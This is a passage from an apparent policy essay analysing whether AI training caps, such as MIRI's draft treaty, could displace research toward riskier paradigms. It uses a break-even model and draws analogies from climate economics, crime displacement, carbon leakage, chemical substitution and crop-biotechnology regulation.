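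### MIRI's proposed treaty

The most detailed of these proposals comes from MIRI, and it gives legal form to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would last, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that they knew how to build such systems safely. The draft sorts training runs by size:

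- Below 10²² operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must hand over their code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10²³ operations.

The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's training-compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could continue to use existing models, and officials could exempt work such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

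To enforce these limits, the draft would give governments 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an illegal run on an undeclared cluster just below that size would be very slow. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward. If a country or company persisted in violating the treaty, coalition members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

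*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier proposal, relied mainly on limiting computing power. Scher and colleagues argue that this is not enough. If algorithms improve threefold each year, after three years the unmonitored 16-chip cluster can do what 432 H100s could do at the start. To keep the original level of assurance, inspectors would then have to find clusters with less computing power than a single H100. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

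The draft's article on restricted research covers four kinds of work: training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, methods for training outside monitored facilities, improvements in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Officials would classify each activity as prohibited or allowed under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

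### Would the treaty cover the alternatives?

The article on research in MIRI's draft extends to "other artificial intelligence paradigms" because, according to the draft's commentary, a ban on machine learning alone "might encourage researchers to develop new AI paradigms" that fall outside the definitions. The commentary mentions brain-inspired AI, connectomics (the mapping of connections in nervous systems), fast genetic algorithms and older symbolic AI.

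It is less clear how far this closes the gap. The commentary describes the wording as allowing restrictions on those fields if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, which suggests that much of this work would be legal at first. Researchers could move there before officials recognised the danger. If someone noticed the work in time, the treaty's director-general could tighten the research rules immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the approval of the United States and China.

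The list of approved techniques has a similar weakness. It applies only above 10²² operations, so it controls new ways of training large models but not smaller experiments. Regulators could use such a list to exclude latent reasoning, but the draft does not make readability a condition for approval. It would restrict research that advances general abilities, whether or not the architecture is readable.

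Small projects are also the hardest to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. They propose that inspectors interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and that governments protect whistleblowers. They think intelligence agencies would probably detect a large secret effort, but concede that an alternative paradigm might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Someone determined to break the treaty would therefore have good reason to choose a method that uses little computing power.

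This does not mean that many people would, since most researchers want legal, paid work, as the draft's commentary notes, and a ban on funding and publication would remove most of what helps a field grow. Unlike a compute cap alone, MIRI's treaty is designed to keep researchers and money out of any AI research that might lead to superintelligence. That makes a large shift less likely, but any shift that did occur would probably be toward work that is hard to detect.

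Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce such a regime. Barnett also worked on the treaty, so the paper is not an independent assessment of it. Barnett rates three developments as almost impossible to reverse: the loss of control through "new paradigms and inference scaling", continued algorithmic progress, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A new paradigm that needed far less computing power could make training thresholds obsolete. The rating for new paradigms is plausible, since governments cannot make people forget a method the way they can confiscate chips. However, it does not measure how likely such a paradigm is, and Barnett calls the possibility speculative.

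Inference scaling may be easier to handle. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a lot of computing power, it may have to run on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. A system that needed little computing power for both training and use would escape this check as well.

Barnett's chart of causes shows failed research restrictions leading to new paradigms, but it has no link from a training cap to new paradigms. Byrnes's argument would add that link. If he is right, a cap makes the restrictions on research more necessary and gives more people a reason to break them.

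Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but admits that verifying them may be difficult. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A government might refuse to let inspectors into a classified programme, and even a government with no such programme would have trouble proving that it had none. The small number of leading researchers helps, because rivals might notice if several disappeared to work in secret. But if AI systems can do the research themselves, Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective.

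Most of the paper's recommendations concern chips. Governments should locate existing ones, keep production concentrated in a few places and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. These measures would do little against a paradigm that ran on ordinary computers. Barnett's proposal that developers report their systems' abilities would be more useful in that case, because an official could learn that a small system was dangerous without finding a large data centre. It would work only if the developers or their employees were willing to report.

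## How much effort would have to move for a restriction to raise risk?

Even if Byrnes is right that a training cap would push some research toward new paradigms, the cap would raise overall risk only if enough research moved to something dangerous enough. A small model illustrates the tradeoff between how much research moves and how dangerous the new paradigm is. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured either quantity for AI.

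### A break-even condition

A rule removes an amount of effort E from paradigm A. A share d of that effort, the displacement share, moves to paradigm B, and the rest leaves AI. Each unit of effort adds hA to the world's risk when people spend it on A, and hB when they spend it on B. The rule then changes total risk by

E(d·hB − hA)

and backfires if d is greater than hA/hB.

Suppose a restriction removes 100 units of effort from A (E = 100), each unit of effort in A carries 1 unit of risk (hA = 1), and 30% of the removed effort moves to B (d = 0.3). If B is twice as dangerous as A per unit of effort, risk changes by 100 × (0.6 − 1), a fall of 40. If B is five times as dangerous, risk changes by 100 × (1.5 − 1), a rise of 50, and the restriction raises risk whenever more than 20% of the effort moves to B.

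| Danger of B per unit of effort (A = 1) | Change in risk if 10% moves | If 30% moves | If 50% moves | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −80 | −40 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | −50 | +50 | +150 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | +200 | +400 | 10% |

If B is no more dangerous than A, the rule can't backfire in this model, because d can't exceed 100%. So anyone who thinks a restriction would backfire has to believe that the alternative is several times worse, that most of the effort would move, or some combination of the two.

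Displaced effort would probably go to several paradigms. Suppose that of the 30 units that move, ten go to latent reasoning with a risk of 5 per unit, ten to state-space models with a risk of 1, and ten to symbolic systems with a risk of 0.5. They add 65 units of risk and the rule removes 100, so risk falls by 35. If all 30 units had gone to latent reasoning, risk would have risen by 50.

### What the model leaves out

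Delay is probably the largest factor this calculation leaves out. In the example where risk rises by 50 units, the rule also slows progress on A. If the rest of AI research carries 1,000 units of risk, and safety researchers use the extra time to cut that by 5%, they remove 50 units and total risk is unchanged. If the rule instead made dangerous AI arrive sooner, as Byrnes expects a pause to do, accounting for timing would increase the estimated risk.

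In the model, hB also depends on how much ability a unit of effort on B produces. B could be five times as dangerous as A at the same level of ability and still have an hB of 1 if a unit of effort on it produced only a fifth as much ability. Many new methods are unproductive, so the first researchers to move might do little harm. But their work makes the method more productive, which raises hB.

Safety researchers may move too. If they followed the displaced effort and brought hB down from 5 to 3, moving 30% of the effort would lower risk by 10 instead of raising it by 50. But fewer people would then be studying the transformers still in use, and some of what the researchers know might not apply to the new systems.

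Finally, all the new effort on B in this model comes from A, but antra expects a pause to attract newcomers too. N units of effort from newcomers to B would add N·hB to the total. With hB at 5 and only 10% of A's effort moving, the rule lowers risk by 50, so ten units of effort from newcomers would cancel the reduction.

### When would a developer switch?

The displacement share depends on many separate decisions by developers. Suppose it costs C to reach some level of ability with A, a rule adds a fraction t to that cost, and B costs k times as much as A did before the rule. A developer who cares only about cost switches when

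1 + t > k.

A 20% compliance cost raises the cost of using A from C to 1.2C, so a method that costs 3C would still be more expensive. The rule would move developers only to methods that cost between C and 1.2C. Developers would have switched to methods cheaper than A anyway, so the rule would not be the cause of those switches. Latent reasoning might belong in either group, depending on how much a developer saves by generating fewer tokens and how much it spends on re-engineering.

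Under a hard cap, B is worth considering whenever the finished system is worth more than kC, the cost of building it with B. If a system worth $6 billion would have cost $1 billion with A and costs $3 billion with B, the developer makes $3 billion by switching. But it might not switch if the best model permitted under the cap is worth $4 billion and costs $500 million, because it would then make $3.5 billion by staying with A. A cap therefore displaces more research when the permitted models are much less valuable than the forbidden ones.

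These calculations treat B's cost as fixed, but research on B lowers it. Economists who study climate policy have worked out the consequences.

### Substitutes and accumulated knowledge

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that makes its output from "clean" and "dirty" inputs, such as renewable and fossil energy. In each period, scientists choose which kind of technology to improve, and they choose the one with the higher expected profit. The ratio of expected profits, clean to dirty, is

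(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad).

Here η is a scientist's chance of success, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers who use the technology, and A is how advanced the technology already is. The constant α measures how much production depends on machines. A high price draws research toward the scarcer input, while a large market and extensive existing knowledge draw it toward the input that is already ahead.

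How easily buyers can substitute one input for the other determines which of these forces is stronger. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and research goes to the more advanced technology, which increases its lead and attracts still more research. If ε is below 1, producers need both inputs, and research goes to the less advanced one.

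This kind of lock-in explains why a temporary policy can have a permanent effect. A government subsidy for clean research helps clean technology catch up. Once it is far enough along, scientists keep working on it because it is profitable, and the subsidy can end. But redirecting research isn't always enough to prevent a disaster. If the elasticity ε is between 1 and 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α is one-third, the use of dirty inputs keeps growing even after all research has become clean, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the policy has to be permanent.

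Delaying the switch from dirty to clean technology lets the gap between them widen, which prolongs the slow growth after the switch. Suppose that α is one-third, ε is 3, and research improves whichever technology it goes to by 10% per period. By their formula, if dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean technology, output takes three periods after the switch to grow as much as it would have grown in one period without it. If dirty technology is eight times as advanced, that growth takes ten periods, and clean technology needs about 22 periods to catch up.

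Some evidence supports the theory. Acemoglu and colleagues cite David Popp, who found in American patent data from 1970 to 1994 that energy prices affected how much energy-saving technology people patented. A later review, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022), describes "ample evidence" that innovation responds to fuel prices and other incentives.

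The same mathematics also applies when policy pushes research in a harmful direction. A cap on large transformers would shrink the market for improvements that matter only at large scale. It would also make highly capable AI scarcer and more expensive, which would reward anyone who could supply it another way. If the cap lasted until an unreadable alternative caught up, research might stay with that alternative after the cap ended.

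That is more likely for alternatives close to today's systems. A looped transformer can do the same jobs as an ordinary one, so it is a near-perfect substitute, and it starts only a little behind. A brain-like learner starts much further back, and a pause of two or three years would probably end long before it caught up by steady progress. But the model includes only steady progress, whereas Byrnes thinks brain-like AI mostly lacks a few ideas. If he is right, somebody could close a large gap suddenly.

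The model also assumes that advances in one technology don't help the other. This is reasonable for coal and solar power but less so for AI, where different designs can use the same chips, data and sometimes the same trained weights. This sharing makes it easier for research to move to an alternative and to move back.

### What happened at a French threshold

Compute thresholds are supposed to burden only the largest models, so it matters how firms behave near a threshold. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied one in French labour law. A firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and take on other duties. The paper's data cover 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007, each with between 10 and 100 employees when it entered the sample.

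The share of firms holding a patent rose almost in a straight line with firm size, then dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Above 50 it rose again, but more slowly.

Firms just under the threshold might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists also examined how firms responded when their foreign markets happened to grow. They calculated this growth for 20,640 exporting manufacturers, based on what each had initially sold abroad. A 10% increase in market size raised patenting by about 1.1% on average two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, which suggests that they passed up chances to grow to avoid crossing the threshold.

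The economists then estimated the size of the burden. Patenting rose with firm size more slowly above the threshold than below it, and the ratio of the upper slope to the lower was 0.949. In their model this ratio equals (1 − τ)^(1/(η−1)), where τ is the tax on profits that would discourage firms as much as the regulation does. Here η is not the quantity from the climate model but a measure of how fast the cost of innovating rises as a firm does more of it. With η at 1.5, a value from earlier research, the exponent is 2, τ is 1 − √0.949, or about 2.6%, and the whole economy loses about 5.7% of its innovation. The loss is sensitive to the assumed η, falling to 2.9% if η is 2 and rising to 9.2% if it is 1.3.

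The loss was confined to minor inventions. For the most-cited 10% of patents, firms just below the threshold responded to growing markets about as much as other firms did, and their response was weaker only for the remaining 90%. A second measure, based on how novel a patent's wording was, gave similar results. The economists' explanation is that a small improvement which takes a firm just past 50 employees isn't worth the new duties, but a major one is, so a firm that innovates at all will aim for a major improvement.

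Major inventions did not clearly become more common. They made up a larger share of the total because minor ones fell, so the finding gives only limited support to the fear that a threshold on AI encourages radical departures. Aghion and colleagues also cite a cross-country study by Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney that found the reverse, that job-protection laws reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. A developer could also respond boldly to a compute threshold without adopting a new paradigm. If its next model would land slightly above 10²⁵ operations and trigger the duties anyway, it might decide to train a far larger transformer.

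Another of their results is more relevant to paradigms. Firms near the threshold filed fewer patents on ordinary technology when their markets grew, but more on automation. The law made employees more expensive, and these firms shifted their research toward needing fewer of them. That fits the expectation that compute thresholds favour methods that need less compute, but the French evidence has no bearing on whether such methods are interpretable. It also comes from small and medium-sized firms, while a few very large companies do most of the research on leading AI systems.

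### Does crime move when police block it?

Criminologists have measured displacement more often than almost anyone else. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by making it harder to commit in particular situations, and concluded that displacement was the exception. When it occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

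The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that researchers observed displacement in 26% of 572 tests and the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits" in which crime also fell outside the project's target, in 27%. The 26% is a share of tests, not of crimes, so it can't serve as a value of d.

The type of displacement matters for the comparison with AI. When researchers looked at neighbouring areas, crime moved in 23% of tests and benefits spread in 37%. But offenders switched to other types of crime in 26% of tests, while benefits spread in 16%. Offenders changed tactics in 22% of tests and benefits spread in 12%, though there were only 49 tests of tactics. Changing paradigm is more like changing tactics than like moving to the next street, so the reassuring results about geography are the least relevant to AI.

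Later reviews mostly examine whether crime moves to other places. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of policing concentrated on small high-crime areas and found that the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, found that displacement was uncommon.

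In a very large experiment in 2016, Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that here, by contrast, crime appeared in most cases to move to neighbouring streets, with property crime moving most easily. According to the working-paper version, the two policies together could not have cut total crime by more than 2–3%. Violent crime may not have moved, and the researchers suggest that crimes with a lasting motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion.

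On that reading, AI companies resemble Bogotá's thieves, because the profit they seek is still available after one way of getting it is blocked. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displaced offenders prefer targets and methods they already know. If developers behave similarly, they will turn to modified transformers well before spiking networks.

### Carbon leakage

Carbon leakage occurs when a climate policy cuts emissions in one place but raises them in another, for instance because steelmaking moves abroad. The leakage rate is the increase elsewhere divided by the cut at home, which is d·hB/hA in the model above. At a rate of 100%, the policy leaves total emissions unchanged.

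Most estimates are far below that. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. The typical range was 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The mean fell to 6% in scenarios with border carbon adjustments, which are charges on the carbon content of imports. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) found a wider range in the models it reviewed, from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Each additional ten percentage points of global emissions covered by a policy reduced the estimated leakage rate by about 4.7 points.

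Chen and colleagues also reviewed studies of what happened after emissions trading began. They found no significant effect on international trade, perhaps because the European Union gave vulnerable industries free allowances for years. But under China's pilot schemes, investment moved to unregulated regions and countries, even though the average carbon price was only about $5 a tonne. Some companies evidently respond to small costs, and French and German evidence indicates that this is particularly true of companies whose operations are easy to relocate.

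Some studies in the review examine rules that exempt smaller emitters, which are more like a compute threshold. They show that such rules push resources toward unregulated firms in the same industry that pollute more. These firms are cheaper because the rule does not apply to them, so the shift does not depend on any new invention.

As a rough guide, if displaced factories are about as dirty as the ones they replace, the leakage rate is close to the displacement share, d. With a displacement share of 14%, an AI restriction would raise risk only if the alternative were more than seven times as dangerous per unit of effort. That threshold falls to about 3.7 times at 27% and 1.1 times at 90%.

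### Why these rates do not carry over to AI

The carbon figures describe familiar goods made in a different place, usually by known methods. A company can move steel production to an existing foreign plant, but an AI developer may have to invent the alternative first, which should make d smaller. But most of the policies behind those figures put a price on carbon rather than forbidding anything, so a hard cap on training might displace much more.

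Nobody has a common unit for comparing the risk from a transformer with the risk from a brain-like learner, which is another obstacle. Economists can subtract one country's carbon dioxide emissions from another's because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. The ratio hB/hA, by contrast, is a matter of judgment, and the break-even share depends on it. For someone who thinks the alternative is ten times as dangerous, break-even comes when only 10% of the effort moves.

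Crime figures have a different weakness. A burglar who moves to another street doesn't make burglary easier for everyone else, but a researcher who gets a new architecture to work may publish it, and other developers can then easily adopt it. An average displacement rate, however well measured, wouldn't account for the possibility that most of the displaced AI research accomplishes nothing while one small group finds a method the whole industry adopts.

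## What replaced other technologies when they were restricted?

Averages for crime and carbon emissions mostly describe people moving a familiar activity to a new place. The concern about AI is that developers will change methods, and several earlier restrictions did push people toward different methods or materials. Chemical regulators use the term "regrettable substitution" for replacing a restricted substance with one that turns out to be as harmful or worse. But some restrictions led to safer substitutes or to hardly any substitution.

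### Near copies of chemicals and drugs

Bisphenol A (BPA) is an ingredient of hard clear plastics, food can linings and the coating on many till receipts. It can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Canada banned it from baby bottles in 2010 and the European Union did the same in 2011. In 2020, an EU limit almost eliminated it from receipts. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF), which have nearly the same structure and so work in many of the same products.

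Their resemblance to BPA also lets BPF and BPS act on the same hormone receptors. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies and found that BPF was on average 1.07 times as oestrogenic as BPA in laboratory tests, and BPS 0.32 times. On this measure, replacing BPA with the same amount of BPF did not reduce oestrogenic activity, while replacing it with BPS cut it by about two-thirds. BPS has other hormonal effects, though, and EU regulators have since listed it as toxic to reproduction.

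People were soon exposed to both substitutes. Hans-Joachim Lehmler and colleagues (2018) found BPS in 89% and BPF in 67% of urine samples that American adults gave in 2013 and 2014, although the typical level of BPA was still more than three times that of either. These figures measure exposure, so they don't show how much harm the switch did. In December 2024 the EU banned BPA, and other bisphenols that it classes as hazardous, from most materials that touch food.

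Drug bans have produced the same pattern more quickly. In March 2011 the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned five synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that act on the same receptors as cannabis. Sellers switched to compounds the ban did not cover. One of these, AMB-FUBINACA, poisoned 33 people in Brooklyn in July 2016. Axel Adams and colleagues (2017), who identified the drug, reported that it was 85 times as potent as THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis, and 50 times as potent as JWH-018, one of the five banned drugs.

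Doctors investigated AMB-FUBINACA because it caused an outbreak, so it isn't a typical substitute. Illegal sellers also have a reason to prefer stronger drugs regardless of which drugs are banned, because they take up less space in a parcel. In 2018 the agency banned almost all chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl at once. New fentanyl relatives became much rarer, but nitazenes, opioids with a different structure, began to spread in 2019.

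Latent reasoning is the AI alternative most like these near copies, because a developer can keep most of an existing model, just as a chemist can keep most of a molecule.

### Why did European law favour random mutation?

Crop breeding is the closest parallel to the argument about AI. European law classified plants by breeding method and was more lenient toward a method whose effects on any particular plant are harder to predict.

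That method is random mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds, plants or cells to radiation or chemicals that alter DNA in unpredictable places, then grow the results and keep plants with useful traits. *In vivo and in vitro random mutagenesis techniques in plants* (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the early twentieth century and credits it with helping to bring thousands of varieties to market. Gene editing is more selective. A tool such as CRISPR guides an enzyme to cut a chosen stretch of DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut leaves a small change.

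A 2001 EU directive requires anyone releasing a genetically modified organism (GMO) to first get an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and then to label, trace and monitor the product. French law exempted all mutagenesis from these requirements. Confédération paysanne, a union of small farmers, and eight other associations challenged the exemption. They argued that mutagenesis had changed since the directive, and that herbicide-resistant varieties made with the newer techniques carried the same risks as other GMOs.

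The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) summarises its ruling that plants from any kind of mutagenesis are GMOs. The EU's GMO directive exempts techniques that breeders have long used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record, but newer techniques, including gene editing, must meet its requirements. The judges reasoned that direct changes to DNA can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and that the new techniques produce varieties at a rate "out of all proportion" to the old ones.

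This result looks perverse if you count mutations. According to *Which Factors Affect the Occurrence of Off-Target Effects*, thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, acquires about one natural mutation per generation, whereas researchers found at least 700 in lines they had treated with a mutagenic chemical. Gene editing can also change DNA in the wrong place, but breeders can remove these off-target changes by crossing the plant with others, or select plants without them.

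*Recommendations for the Assessment of Potential Environmental Effects of Genome-Editing Applications* objects that such comparisons unfairly favour gene editing. Breeders who use random mutagenesis also remove unwanted mutations in later generations, so a count taken straight after treatment overstates how many reach the field. Off-target edits also cluster where the DNA resembles the intended target, so a low total can hide a high rate at particular sites. This is a good objection because a crop's safety depends on the finished variety. It weakens the argument that the Court favoured the riskier method, but random mutagenesis is still less precise than gene editing.

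The Court relied on breeders' decades of experience with how irradiated crops turn out, even though breeders know less about what radiation has changed in a given plant than about what an editing tool has changed. A similar exemption in AI law would favour transformers, which have the longest record among today's leading systems. The European case therefore supports only part of the backfire argument. It shows that a rule about methods can favour a less precise method, but that method was already established, whereas Byrnes and others fear a move to something new.

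Sorting by method also led to a dispute about the boundaries between methods. In 2020 France's highest administrative court distinguished random mutagenesis of whole plants or plant parts from random mutagenesis of cells in a dish. Mullins and colleagues, advising the European Commission, found no scientific basis for the distinction. A mutagen acts on DNA inside the cell in both settings, and the resulting plants can be indistinguishable. The Court of Justice extended the exemption to cells in 2023, according to Euroseeds' *European Court of Justice clarifies the non-GMO status of in-vitro mutagenesis* (2023). Euroseeds, which represents seed companies, welcomed the ruling because such varieties had been on the market for years.

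The 2018 ruling seems to have changed what breeders did, although the evidence comes from companies that wanted looser rules. In an industry survey, about 40% of small and medium-sized companies and a third of large ones had stopped or reduced their work on new breeding techniques. Large companies with major markets outside the EU had all shifted their product development toward those markets, but only about a fifth of the smaller ones had. Around half of the small and medium-sized companies continued at least some projects at the same level, often because they used gene editing only to study what genes do, which did not create a product that needed authorisation.

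Much of the effort therefore stopped or moved abroad. Some of it seems to have gone into better random mutagenesis. Seed World describes FIND-IT, the brewer Carlsberg's method for searching very large collections of randomly mutated plants, as particularly attractive where GMO law is strict. But the method is also sometimes the only option for crops that laboratories cannot yet engineer, so the law may explain only part of its appeal. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of European breeders' restricted work shifted to other methods, and the survey's percentages are shares of companies, not of money or scientists.

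The EU has now changed course with a new regulation on gene-edited plants. The European Commission reports that it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the ruling. Until then, the old GMO rules still cover these plants.

The new law classifies plants mainly by their final genetic make-up. According to the European Parliament's announcement, which appears in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will count as category 1. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, the law will treat it like a conventional plant. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the GMO rules. The law also takes some account of what a plant is for, since it excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides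 or produce insecticides from category 1.

### American crops outside the plant-pest rule

The United States drew the line differently. Greg Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, explains that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has authority over "plant pests", organisms that can damage or cause disease in plants. From 1987 it therefore regulated an engineered plant if any of the new DNA came from a listed pest or a listed pest had carried the DNA into the plant.

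The USDA's plant pest rules covered most early engineered crops because developers made them with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes crown gall disease in plants. The bacterium naturally inserts some of its own DNA into plants, and biotechnologists use disabled strains to insert genes of their choice. The main alternative is the gene gun, which fires tiny gold or tungsten beads coated with DNA into plant cells. The gene gun is not an organism, so a developer who used it and avoided DNA from plant pests did not need the USDA's permission.

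The gene gun can cause more unintended changes to the genome. *Unintended Genomic Outcomes in Current and Next Generation GM Techniques* reviewed seven articles on it, which most often reported multiple copies of the inserted DNA, damage to chromosomes, and small insertions or deletions. In one experiment on rice and maize, researchers found large deletions, broken-off chromosomes and signs of chromothripsis, in which a chromosome shatters and the cell joins the pieces in the wrong order. The cells were grown in culture, so breeders might have discarded many of the damaged lines before growing a crop from them. Even so, the rule gave developers a reason to choose a method that could be less precise than the one it regulated.

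Some of them seem to have done so deliberately. *Genetically engineered crops that fly under the US regulatory radar* (Camacho, Van Deynze and Chi-Ham, 2014) examined 26 letters asking the USDA whether a product needed its approval. Nine concerned plants made with a gene gun, including switchgrass for biofuel and lawn grasses that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. The USDA decided none of the nine fell under its rules. In 2012, for the first time, it placed more products outside its rules than it approved through the full process.

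The delivery method determined whether the USDA regulated two of the fruits in that survey. Wageningen University in the Netherlands had made a disease-resistant apple using only genes from sexually compatible plants, and the University of Florida had made a grape with more pigment using grape genes. The USDA regulated the apple because the Dutch researchers used *Agrobacterium*, but not the grape, because the Florida researchers used a gene gun.

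Eight of the nine gene-gun plants were grasses, though, and *Agrobacterium* naturally infects a different group of plants, so some developers may have picked the gene gun because it worked better on grasses. But avoiding the rule also meant keeping all pest DNA out of the inserted material, which convenience explains less well. Camacho and colleagues suggest only that avoidance "may be a deliberate strategy", particularly for small organisations.

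A larger dataset supports them. *Lessons for a SECURE Future* (George, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) collected 301 submissions made to the USDA over 30 years, of which 131 were petitions for approval and 170 were letters asking whether the rules applied. The great majority of the petitions involved *Agrobacterium*, while the great majority of the letters about plants with added genes involved gene guns. The USDA confirmed that 165 of the 170 products in the letters were exempt.

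More of the letters concerned gene editing than adding genes with a gene gun, and most of the gene-editing projects used *Agrobacterium* to deliver the editing tool. The rule allowed this as long as no pest DNA remained in the final plant. The loophole therefore led some developers to a cruder technique and others to a more precise one, depending on the crop and the trait they wanted. A compute threshold, which favours any efficient method, could have similarly mixed effects.

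The rule affected small developers most. Between 2011 and 2020, large companies filed 82% of the petitions, while small and medium-sized companies sent half of the letters and universities most of the rest. The large companies did not abandon their herbicide- and insect-resistant crops for gene editing, because they could spread the cost of a petition over large sales of maize or soybeans in a way that a university with a new grass could not. If AI developers behave the same way, a requirement with a fixed cost would redirect small laboratories more than the leading companies, which do most of the research that worries supporters of a pause.

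The public could also learn less about products outside the rule. More than half of the letters withheld at least one gene, trait or method as confidential business information, whereas petitions disclosed these details. George and colleagues suggest that secrecy may have attracted some developers as much as the lighter regulation did. A similar loss of information in AI would matter even if the new systems were no harder to interpret, because regulators would know less about what developers were building.

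In 2020, the USDA tried to stop regulating plants by the method used to make them. Its new rule, SECURE, based regulation mainly on the properties of the finished plant. George and colleagues applied the rule to the old submissions. Even if every product with too little public information had been exempt, SECURE would have regulated about 41% of the products, compared with 43% under the old system. The rule would have changed which products needed review much more than how many.

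A federal court struck down SECURE in December 2024 because USDA had violated rulemaking law, and the ruling restored the plant-pest test. NSCEB's *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), from a US commission on biotechnology and national security, says the test puts well-understood plants through needless review and takes time away from novel ones. In May 2026, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked the public for alternatives and stated that decades of reviews had found no plant-pest risks unique to engineered plants. The American case is therefore good evidence that a poorly targeted rule can change which techniques people use, but no evidence that the change caused harm.

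### Stem cells and the ozone layer

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could spend federal money only on cell lines that already existed, because making a new line destroyed an embryo. They could still create new lines with private or state money.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited important early work in the field. They compared American with foreign papers before and after the policy, and used RNA interference, another new area of biology, to control for changes that affected American biology in general. American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, but mostly between 2001 and 2003. The recovery came from elite universities and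 from Americans who worked with foreign partners. Much of the displaced research therefore continued with different funding or collaborators.

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto found an alternative to using embryos. By adding four genes to ordinary mouse cells, they made induced pluripotent stem cells, which behave much like embryonic ones. The following year Yamanaka's group and an American one did the same with human cells. Supporters of the Bush policy gave it some of the credit, but it didn't apply to scientists in Japan, and Yamanaka had chosen his candidate genes partly from research on embryonic stem cells. The American limits may have increased interest in alternatives, but Furman, Murray and Stern's study does not test whether they did. The new cells avoided the ethical objection, but one of the four added genes can cause cancer, and in an early experiment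 it caused tumours in about a fifth of the offspring of mice made with the cells.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of a restriction that led to something safer. It required countries to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, because their chlorine destroys the ozone layer. Industry first replaced many of them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the ozone layer. A kilogram of HCFC-22, for example, destroys about 5.5% as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11. Amendments in 1992 set a schedule for phasing out HCFCs too, and governments brought the dates forward in 2007.

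Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, contain no chlorine, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the planet about as much as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The figure for CFC-12, which it replaced in car air conditioners, is about 10,900 kilograms, so the substitute was better for both the ozone layer and the climate. But HFC use kept growing, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to cut it by more than 80% over the following decades.

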